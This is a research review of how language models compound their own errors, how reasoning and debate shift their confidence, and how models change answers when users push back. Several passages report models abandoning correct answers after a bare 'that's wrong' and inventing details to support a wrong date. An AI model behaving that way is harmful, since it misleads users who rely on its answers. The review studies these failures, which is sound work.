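The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions for GPT-4 and ChatGPT. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. To justify a wrong answer, a model would have to give something easy to check, such as a pair of factors, a senator's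 name or a flight that wasn't on the list.

GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time. Whenever the answer was wrong, the model went on to justify it. The researchers took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it later rejected |
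|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 64% | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |

Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. (The paper gives ChatGPT's figure for senators as 68.6%, but 98 out of 153 is 64%, which would lower its average to 66%.) Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added the open model Llama 2 70B in the published version, and it rejected 94%.

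These rates may overstate what the models knew. Most numbers are not factors of 9677 and most pairs of cities have no direct flight, so a model that tended to answer "no" would score well without knowing much. ChatGPT evidently didn't do this with factors, since it rejected only 37% of the false ones. The experiment also compares two different tasks. Judging whether 13 divides 9677 may be easier than finding factors while writing an explanation, even for a model that hasn't yet committed to an answer.

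### Why the first word can be a guess

A person could test whether 9677 is prime by dividing it by each of the 25 primes below its square root, which is about 98. A model that starts its reply with "Yes" or "No" has to do this work before writing anything. It produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number one after another.

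In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer, the standard design for language models, can do in one pass. If its calculations have limited numerical precision, it can solve only problems in a class called TC0, meaning those a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages, however large the input. Zhang and colleagues argue that finding a route through a network and testing whether a number is prime fall outside this class, if some standard conjectures in complexity theory are true.

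This argument better explains why models must fail on large enough inputs than why GPT-4 failed on these, because a model could in principle memorise the roughly 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000. The argument also doesn't cover the senator questions, which GPT-4 got wrong about as often as the others.

A model that can't work out the answer in time has to guess or say it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward guessing. Only about one in nine numbers in this range is prime, so "No" is a sensible guess.

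The second false statement comes from snowballing, in which the model continues from its first error. After "No, 9677 is not a prime number. It can be factored into", the likely continuation is a pair of numbers, and any pair is wrong because 9677 is prime. The model could avoid the second error only by taking back the first, which GPT-4 did in a few cases. The 2024 version of the paper suggests that models see few such retractions in training because people correct their drafts before publishing them.

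In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that doesn't assume models tend to stay consistent. Words in the context, relevant or not, make associated words more likely. In one example, adding "he never watched the Lion King" to a description of a singer made a model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film. A false statement could make related false statements more likely in the same way, though the researchers present this as an intuition and did not test it on snowballing.

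### What reasoning first did and didn't fix

If the model errs because it answers too early, having it reason first should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions. ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60% to 9%, and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. Both models got every senator question right.

The mistakes the models still made usually snowballed. ChatGPT could reject the false claims behind 123 of its 141 remaining wrong answers, and GPT-4 could do so for 55 of 58. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when there were only two, and then planned a route using the nonexistent third flight. Reasoning prevented many first errors, but an error within the reasoning could still lead to another.

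The instruction was also less reliable on harder questions. The 2024 version of the paper combined three problems in each question, for example by asking whether any of three numbers was not prime. Even with the instruction, both models got more than half of these questions wrong, often because they still committed to an answer before working it out. For Llama 2 70B, the instruction had mixed results even on the original questions.

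Changing how the software picks words didn't help much either. Error rates stayed similarly high when it chose more randomly. Beam search keeps several possible replies going at once, so it could in principle drop one that started badly. When Llama 2 70B used beam search with ten possible replies, it made fewer errors on primes but more on senators, and its average error rate stayed at 67%.

### Correcting the user but not itself

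*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) ran a more controlled test by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." The model explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped writing without correcting it when the error was in its own reply.

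Tsui calls this gap a blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot would be 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

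This shows that the models had the knowledge to correct the error, but not that they left it uncorrected because it was their own. The difference could also arise because a model must begin a new reply after the user's message, whereas its own reply may already look finished. Adding "Wait" after the error, so that the model had to continue, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

Training probably contributes. The typical reply in the example conversations used to train ordinary chat models contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training one model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot for its own mistakes by 76.0%.

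Tsui planted these errors, and the result was very different for mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented those mistakes to the same models as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, far below the 67% and 87% that Zhang and colleagues found. Zhang's questions produced false claims that were easy to check one at a time, whereas an ordinary mistake may be somewhere in a long solution or concern a fact the model doesn't have. A model may therefore fail to recognise most everyday errors even if it starts afresh.

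### Mistakes in earlier turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, planted errors in models' earlier replies. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. They counted a new total as right if the model had added correctly to the previous one, so a planted error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

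Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on the 100th turn when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. The conversation was equally long each time, so its length can't explain the fall. Larger models completed longer tasks, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

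Reasoning helped less when the task drew the model's attention to the mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems that each came with a wrong solution, and had them check that solution before writing their own. On competition mathematics, most of the open models were about 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate than when they saw the problem alone. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 6 points on any of the four competitions.

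Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made without seeing it. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the solution wrong, it did much worse than when it had not seen the solution, though two Nvidia models largely recovered in such cases.

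### How long uncertainty lasts after a false claim

These experiments count errors, so they don't show whether a model becomes more certain after making one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined this in long factual replies by small Qwen3 models. A Claude model with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. For reference, the study also computed a larger model's probabilities for each next token in the same replies, usually with Qwen3-14B.

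For every word the model might write next, Chakrabarti calculated a disagreement d:

d = log(model's probability) − log(reference's probability)

A positive d means that the model thinks the word is more likely than the reference does. The average of d, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is the average gap between them. The variance of d shows how much the disagreement differs from word to word. The two are related by a standard identity:

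average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

Suppose a model is writing where someone was born and gives Paris 60% and Lyon 40%. The reference gives Paris 60%, Lyon 10% and other towns the rest. The gap d is 0 for Paris and log 4, or about 1.39, for Lyon. The average gap is 0.4 × 1.39, or 0.55, and the variance is 0.46. If the reference had also given 60% and 40%, the average and variance would both be zero. The model is equally unsure between the two cities in both cases, so its uncertainty alone doesn't show whether it differs from the reference.

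Chakrabarti measured that uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Entropy and both measures of disagreement jumped at the start of the first unsupported claim in a reply. Across four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, half of the temporary rise in entropy disappeared within 0.2 to 0.9 tokens. The average gap took 2.5 to 3.1 tokens to fall by half, and the spread (the square root of the variance) took 3.4 to 4.6.

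In Qwen3-8B, entropy rose from 0.57 to 1.39 and then settled at 0.63, slightly above where it started, so the fall doesn't mean that the false claim made the model more certain than before. The quick fall may also have little to do with the claim, because the rest of a name is easy to predict once a model has written the first part, as with "Almaty" in the earlier example. The spread lasted only a few tokens longer, and the difference was smaller when Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3 as the reference.

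Chakrabarti measures only the model's next-word probabilities, which is not enough evidence to describe the lasting disagreement as invisible to the model itself, as Chakrabarti does. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues found with Gemma 3 that a model's activations can contain information about its mistakes that its token probabilities do not.

### Whether larger models snowball faster

Chakrabarti also compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. Models make more false claims about topics they know little about, which would produce runs of errors even without snowballing. The figures below include only replies with both kinds of claim, which reduces this problem.

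| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

For the largest of these models, an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported. This ratio rises with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that larger models snowball faster. But the largest model was less likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim (50%) than the smallest model was after a supported one (74%).

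Part of the rise in the ratio is also arithmetic. The smallest model's claims were unsupported 74% of the time even after a supported one, so a rate of 100% after an unsupported one would have given a ratio of only 1.35. The difference in percentage points barely changes from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In a smaller test with 32 prompts, Chakrabarti had the models always choose the most likely word. The ratio was then highest for the 4-billion-parameter model, at 2.14, and was 1.79 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

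The same issue affects the finding that larger models get worse faster over the course of a reply. In one set of prompts, the share of unsupported claims rose by about 14% for the smallest model, from roughly 63% at the start to 72% at the end, and by 153% for the largest, a 32-billion-parameter model, from roughly 11% to 28%. The largest model's increase was also bigger in percentage points, but that model remained far more accurate throughout.

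Runs of errors can also come from uneven knowledge within a topic. A model might have learned much about a scientist's work but little about her childhood. It could then make several false claims in a row about her childhood even if none caused the others.

The models in this study had at most 32 billion parameters and ran with reasoning turned off, so the trend may not hold for the much larger reasoning models that companies now offer. Qwen3-14B is also an imperfect reference, since about 31% of its own claims on these prompts were unsupported.

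### Intervening while the model writes

To test whether the spread causes later errors, Chakrabarti ran the reference alongside each model and changed the model's word probabilities as it wrote. Whenever the reference strongly favoured a word that the model rated too low, the software adjusted the model's probabilities over the next few words to halve the variance of the disagreement while keeping the average gap the same.

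Across six models from three families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the reply fell by 35% to 74%. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 35% to 13%. The replies were about as long and made nearly as many claims as before, so the models weren't avoiding errors by saying less. Adjustments meant to increase the variance had little or no benefit in the four Qwen and OLMo models, which suggests that the improvement depended on reducing the variance, not just on intervening.

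The size of the effect is less certain because Chakrabarti reported the best of several settings for each model, and four of the six models had only about 20 replies. The adjustment also uses the reference's knowledge to determine which words become less likely, so the reference can steer the model away from particular false words even when the average gap is fixed. The method needs a stronger model running throughout, and Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit, not a practical fix.

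It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from breaking a chain of errors, since the adjustments could prevent each false claim directly. A second test adjusted only the words between one false claim and the next, and the next claim was no longer false in 21% to 60% of cases. But Chakrabarti chose replies whose second claim was false, so regenerating the passage would have produced some true claims by chance. Qwen3-8B, for example, followed an unsupported claim with a supported one about half the time without intervention.

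### Agreement between repeated answers

A common way to detect doubtful claims is to ask a model the same question several times. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread after grouping them by meaning. The score is zero if all ten answers are Paris, however they are worded, and high if they are split among several cities. A high score suggests that the model may be making the answer up.

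Chakrabarti compared each unsupported claim with 25 replies to the same prompt, sorting the replies by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. This produced a score, with higher values giving a stronger warning of an error. The average score was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another than for the first in a run. The score therefore gave a weaker warning of the later errors, which were nearly four times as common as the first ones.

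This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had become surer, because a low score can mean either that the replies agree on a claim or that hardly any of them discuss it. The comparison replies started from the original prompt, without the first false claim, so many of them may not have mentioned the second. If one reply supports a claim and the other 24 don't mention it, the score is about 0.17, which is also the average for Qwen3-8B's later errors.

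Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave seven open models difficult four-option science questions, with a randomly chosen wrong option planted as the model's answer in earlier turns. Each model then answered every question 50 times. The entropy of those answers ranges from 0, when all 50 are the same, to 2, when they are evenly divided among the options. Qwen2.5-7B's average entropy fell from 0.58 with no planted answers to 0.09 after two and 0.02 after five. When this model answered wrongly after five planted answers, it repeated the planted option 83% of the time.

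Nam and colleagues describe this as the models becoming more confident. Of these results, it is the closest to a rise in confidence in a wrong answer, and it occurred even though the models hadn't chosen that answer themselves. But the models may simply have been continuing a pattern, because the conversation repeated the same question and reply five times. Entropy also fell when the planted answers were right.

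None of these researchers asked the models how sure they were. A model that gives the same wrong option 50 times out of 50 might still report 60% confidence, because stated confidence doesn't always change with the probabilities behind an answer.

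## How reasoning and debate change confidence

A model that reasons before it answers adds its own arguments to its context, which can affect its confidence. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured this effect on more than 15,000 MMLU questions, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They used one prompt that asked for only the letter of the correct option and another that asked the model to think through at least three steps first. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to its chosen letters under the two prompts.

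All seven models gave their chosen letters a higher average probability after reasoning. They also answered more questions correctly, which could justify some of the increase. But the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

Reasoning changes some answers, so a model gets partly different questions wrong with and without it. Fu and colleagues therefore separately analyzed the questions where a model chose the same option both times. Accuracy on these questions is the same with and without reasoning, so any change in expected calibration error (ECE) must come from the probabilities. ECE rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. On the full set of questions, ECE fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, probably because reasoning corrected enough of their mistakes.

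### Where the doubt goes

The model writes its answer letter right after its reasoning, so a paragraph arguing for option c makes "c" the likely next token even if the argument is unsound. Suppose a model that answers directly gives c a probability of 60% and b 40%. When it reasons first, it argues for c six times out of ten and for b the other four, and each time it gives the matching letter 98%.

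Its average probability for c is then 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 60%, the same as before, but the probability of whichever letter it chooses has risen to 98%. The model is still as unsure between b and c, but its uncertainty now affects which argument it writes rather than the probability it gives the final letter. A researcher could detect this uncertainty only by having the model reason about the question several times.

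This would also help explain why wrong answers gained more. Models usually give wrong answers a lower probability to begin with, which leaves more room for an increase.

Agreement with the reasoning can't be the whole explanation. One question asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model's reasoning listed a slow heartbeat as a symptom, but the model then correctly chose it as the exception and gave it a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly.

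### Reasoning that considers alternatives

Reasoning often makes a model's stated confidence better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, trained to think at length before answering, with ordinary models built on the same base models. All the models worked through each question step by step, then placed their confidence in one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

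In 33 of the 36 combinations of reasoning model and question set, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure than the ordinary model it was compared with. That count may be wrong, because the paper prints identical results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on all six question sets. On trivia questions, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen was about as accurate as the ordinary model Qwen2.5 (73% and 72%), but its expected calibration error, where lower is better, was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 gave a confidence of about 85% or 95% for more than 80% of its answers.

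To find out which parts of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. They then gave the edited text back to R1-Distill-Qwen and asked for its answer and confidence.

| Reasoning the model could see | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the part assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without that part or hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
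| Without that part, alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the model's reasoning left only the steps that supported its final answer. The model was then about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning at all, although its accuracy barely changed. The edited reasoning was also shorter, but length alone doesn't seem to improve calibration, since making models think for longer did not reliably improve it.

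This may explain why the two studies disagree. Fu and colleagues tested ordinary models and asked for only a few steps of reasoning. If the models mostly wrote arguments for an option they already favored, their confidence would rise without any new information. The ordinary models in the other study fit this explanation, because on NonambigQA they were best calibrated before any reasoning and worse by the end. But the studies also measured confidence differently, so the kind of reasoning may account for only part of the disagreement.

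Confidence can also fall during reasoning. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, a reasoning model's answer to a history question was "Cleisthenes" throughout. The model's stated confidence rose when its reasoning included a supporting fact, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when the reasoning ruled him out.

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model on 270 questions. When the model reasoned for a few hundred tokens, its average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, while its confidence in correct answers stayed near 95%. Its accuracy also rose from 41% to 63%, so the averages for wrong answers before and after cover partly different questions. On factual questions, accuracy hardly changed, but stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.84.

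GPT-4o-mini could predict the model's errors from the reasoning alone about as well as the model's own ratings did. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model can't access its own uncertainty until it has written out the alternatives. This doesn't hold for models in general, because Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found a confidence signal in Gemma 3 that formed without any written reasoning. But if a model bases its rating largely on the alternatives in the text, it is likely to report little doubt after one-sided reasoning.

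### When more reasoning doesn't find the answer

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied how long OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned. Calibration improved when longer reasoning made the models more accurate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA's factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, while ECE rose by much more.

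The researchers then looked only at questions whose answers stayed wrong at every setting. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average stated confidence, which rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

This is direct evidence of higher stated confidence in wrong answers, but the choice of questions could produce some of the rise. It leaves out wrong answers that longer reasoning corrected, where the model lost confidence in its original answer. In the remaining cases, reasoning found nothing useful or found something misleading, and even a rational reasoner's confidence could rise on average. The SimpleQA result doesn't have this problem because it covers all the questions.

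More reasoning can also make a model more willing to answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions and told most of them to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points. With shorter reasoning, it had declined to answer 95% of the questions that it got wrong only with longer reasoning. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, mostly because it declined more often.

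In one case, gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" while inventing details to support the wrong date. The researchers see this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through short reasoning on average, but only 17% of the way through long reasoning. The lower percentage doesn't show that the model settled on its answers sooner, because the long reasoning was more than eight times as long, and 17% of it is about three times as many tokens as 46% of the short reasoning.

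Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, describe a similar process called "hypothesis lock-in", in which a model's first guess makes supporting text more likely, and that text then raises the model's confidence in the guess. Their experiment gives this idea little support. On 47 trick questions, the expected calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning.

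The effect of longer reasoning also varies with the task. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict how confident experts were in statements about climate. Its predictions were too high by 6 percentage points without reasoning and by 21 points with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. But *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that on problems with many solutions, models that reasoned at length became less confident as the problems got harder, whereas models that reasoned briefly stayed overconfident.

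### Asking a model to think again

These experiments mostly compare separate attempts at a question. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, instead measured confidence twice in the same conversation. They put 187 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect to GPT-4o, and after each answer asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then told it that they always ask for a double-check, and asked it to think again carefully.

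GPT-4o kept 98% of its answers, and its accuracy stayed at 67%. But the share of answers with a confidence of 95 or more rose from 40% to 66%.

GPT-4o was also highly confident in more of its wrong answers after it thought again. In the paper's figures, it gave 40% of its answers a confidence of 95% or more the first time and 66% the second time, and the accuracy of those answers fell from 80% to 76%. Wrong answers with these ratings therefore rose from about 8% of all answers (0.40 × 0.20) to about 16% (0.66 × 0.24). They made up about a quarter of all its wrong answers the first time and about half the second time.

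This closely resembles the Almaty example, because the model kept its answers and reported more confidence without learning anything from the user. The researchers had also told it to be brief, so it wrote little reasoning that could have justified the increase.

Other models responded differently. The share of answers rated 95 or more rose only from 78% to 84% for GPT-4 Turbo and fell from 86% to 78% for Mistral Large 2. In Tran's experiment, simply asking Qwen2.5-7B to answer again lowered its stated confidence.

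### Measuring whether opinions harden

For a rational reasoner, the Martingale Score of He and colleagues should be zero. It is the slope in the equation

change in belief = slope × starting belief + constant + error

Suppose a model considers four claims and changes its beliefs as follows.

| Starting belief | Later belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | −3 points |
| 40% | 39% | −1 point |
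| 60% | 61% | +1 point |
| 80% | 83% | +3 points |

Each additional 20 points of starting belief adds 2 points to the change, so the score is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. The model becomes surer of claims it already thought likely and more doubtful of those it thought unlikely. The published scores are for a single step of reasoning, and the effect can build up over several steps. If each step increases a belief's distance from 50% by 10%, a belief of 80% will reach about 98% after five steps.

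He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. They also varied the instructions, sometimes telling the model to question its views or to defend them. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for forum opinions, so the models' views hardened most where there was no clear right answer.

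Hardening could be harmless if the model's first guesses were too cautious. A model might start near 50% and move away from it as it worked out what it knew. In that case, its forecasts should become more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

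On forecasting questions, combinations with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those around 0.04 did worse. This link remained after the researchers controlled for differences such as model and instructions. They did not establish a similar link for the decisions about papers.

These scores came from GPT-4o, which read each model's reasoning as an independent observer and gave its own probability after every step. The hardening therefore reflects how convincing the reasoning seemed to GPT-4o, and the models might have reported different confidence if asked.

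DeepSeek R1 was the only model in the main experiment trained to reason at length, and it hardened less than the others. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that such models are better calibrated. Hardening was also weaker when two copies of a model debated a question from opposite sides. In debates about forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly found that judges were better calibrated after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, although they were overconfident in both cases.

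### Debaters who both expect to win

Hearing both sides may help an observer, but the debaters can become overconfident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) organised 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each model argued its assigned side in an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

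The researchers also ran three sets of debates between copies of the same model. The table shows the average bets.

| Debaters | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Copies that knew their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

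Only one side can win a debate, so the two debaters' chances should add up to 100%. In the debates between different models, the average final bets added up to about 167%, and both sides ended at 75% or more in 61.7% of these debates. This shows that the bets were too high regardless of who won, which is useful because the researchers' panel of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of cases.

### Whether unbiased debaters could bet the same way

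The bets measured how strongly each debater expected to win. A debater can expect to win with a claim it considers false, and policy motions have no agreed right answer. A higher bet therefore doesn't show stronger belief in the motion, though this doesn't explain why the bets rose.

The models also didn't choose their sides, so the rise can't be choice-supportive bias. An advantage for one side can't explain the rise either. The AI judges favoured the side opposing the motion in 71.7% of debates, but a debater who knew this would bet about 72% when opposing and 28% when proposing, so the average bet would still be 50%.

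The timing of the bets is a more plausible cause. Each debater bet after giving its newest speech but before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. A rational debater would allow for the unseen speech, so its average bet would stay at 50%. But a debater might have judged only the speeches it had seen. After the openings, it would not have seen either side answer the other. After its rebuttal, it would have answered its opponent's opening without seeing any answer to its own. Even a neutral reader of the same incomplete debate might think this debater was now ahead.

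Timing could therefore explain a rise between the first two bets without any bias towards the debater's own claims. It is a less convincing explanation for a rise at the final bet, because by then the debater had received its opponent's rebuttal. Among the copies told that their chance was 50%, confidence rose by 7.1 points in total. Of that rise, 5.8 points came between the first two bets, and the later increase was not statistically significant. Researchers could test the timing explanation by asking a neutral model to judge each incomplete debate.

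Some of the rise in these debates may also have been a correction of opening bets that were too low. Although the models had been told that their chance was 50%, Gemini 2.0 Flash's opening bets averaged 36% and Qwen Max's averaged 43%. If both had moved up to 50%, that alone would have raised the overall average by about 2 points.

Telling the models to think of their bets as dollar amounts could also have inflated the bets, because someone with a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet might reasonably stake all $100. But the models seem to have treated their bets mostly as probabilities, since their average opening bet was 50 when they were told their chance of winning was 50%.

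In another test, Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might. Bets then rose only from 67% to 70%. The bets were timed the same way, so that timing doesn't make a large rise inevitable. The new instructions may have made debaters less biased towards their own arguments, or led them to allow for the speech they hadn't seen.

### Debates about facts

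*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studied debates between AI agents about whether source texts supported particular claims. The agents' confidence in the second round had a correlation of 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but only 0.10 with whether they were right. Squaring these correlations shows that first-round confidence accounts for about 48% of the variation in second-round confidence, and correctness for about 1%.

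The debate made confidence slightly more informative, raising its AUROC for predicting correctness from 0.535 to 0.606. But answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right only about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. These results show that agents who started out confident tended to stay confident, which could happen even if their average confidence did not rise.

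## When a user says the answer is wrong, or right

A user who doubts an answer usually argues less than a debater does, and may only ask "Are you sure?" In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues tested ten models with challenges like this in the FlipFlop experiment. The challenges contained no facts or arguments, yet the models often abandoned correct answers, and their accuracy fell. The experiment counted how often models changed their answers, so it doesn't show what happened to a model's confidence when it kept its answer.

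Tran tested this more directly. Before collecting data, Tran predicted that a model's stated confidence would rise after a user called its answer wrong and named a wrong answer instead. The stated confidence fell by an average of 0.17.

### Saying "wrong" and supplying an answer

Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then replayed each conversation with different second messages from the user. The last four columns of the table show average changes over all questions. Sequence likelihood is token-probability confidence averaged over the tokens of the answer, and the probe is explained below.

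| User's second message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| "Yes, that's correct" | 2 | 8 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 | −0.16 | – | – | – |
| Says it is wrong and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
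| Says it is wrong and names the right answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user said only that the answer was wrong, the model gave up 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected only 12 of its 81 wrong ones. When the user also gave the right answer, the model corrected 65. (Most of the 15 apparent losses in the last row are scoring errors.) Saying the model was wrong added little to this, since the model still corrected 57 when the user gave only the right answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer without saying the model was wrong, the model gave up 77 right answers, compared with 30 when the user did both.

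Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the answer in the user's message, not the verdict. This is a good description of how errors get repaired, but the verdict alone clearly has an effect too. It made the model drop most of its right answers, though it didn't indicate what to replace them with.

The difference in repairs held across the other models and question sets. In every full-size comparison, models repaired at least four times as many errors when the user named the right answer as when the user asked again or agreed.

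Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models counterarguments to their own answers, sometimes as a follow-up from a user and sometimes side by side with the original answer for the model to judge. The models adopted the same counterargument more often when it came from a user. Detailed reasoning made a counterargument more persuasive, even when the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion.

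### How far stated confidence fell

The earlier comparison with a request to answer again attributed only 0.07 of the 0.17 fall in stated confidence to the challenge. But that request also told the model not to change its answer "unless you are sure you were wrong", which hints at a mistake. When the user wrote only "Again, briefly", stated confidence fell by 0.01. By this comparison, the challenge accounts for 0.16 of the 0.17 fall. The short request also added a turn, so the small fall is evidence against Tran's suggestion that stated confidence falls with the number of turns.

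The direction matches the latitude experiment, where opposing advice lowered Gemma's token-probability confidence too far. However, Tran's averages combine right and wrong answers, and some of those answers changed between turns. Qwen2.5-7B also started out underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 28% when 59% of its answers were right, whereas most models in earlier experiments started out overconfident.

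Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell after all four main messages (every row of the table except the bare challenge) on all six sets of questions that Tran gave it, but the fall appeared in no other family of models. Some models' ratings were unusable. Microsoft's Phi-4 reported more confidence after all four messages, including the challenge that named a wrong answer.

Phi-4 also rarely changed its answer, abandoning only 8 right answers after that challenge, so it is the study's closest example of a model that keeps its answers when challenged and reports more confidence in them. But about 70% of those answers were right, and Tran doesn't report how much its confidence in the wrong ones rose. Its confidence also rose when the user merely asked again, so the challenge may not be the reason for the increase.

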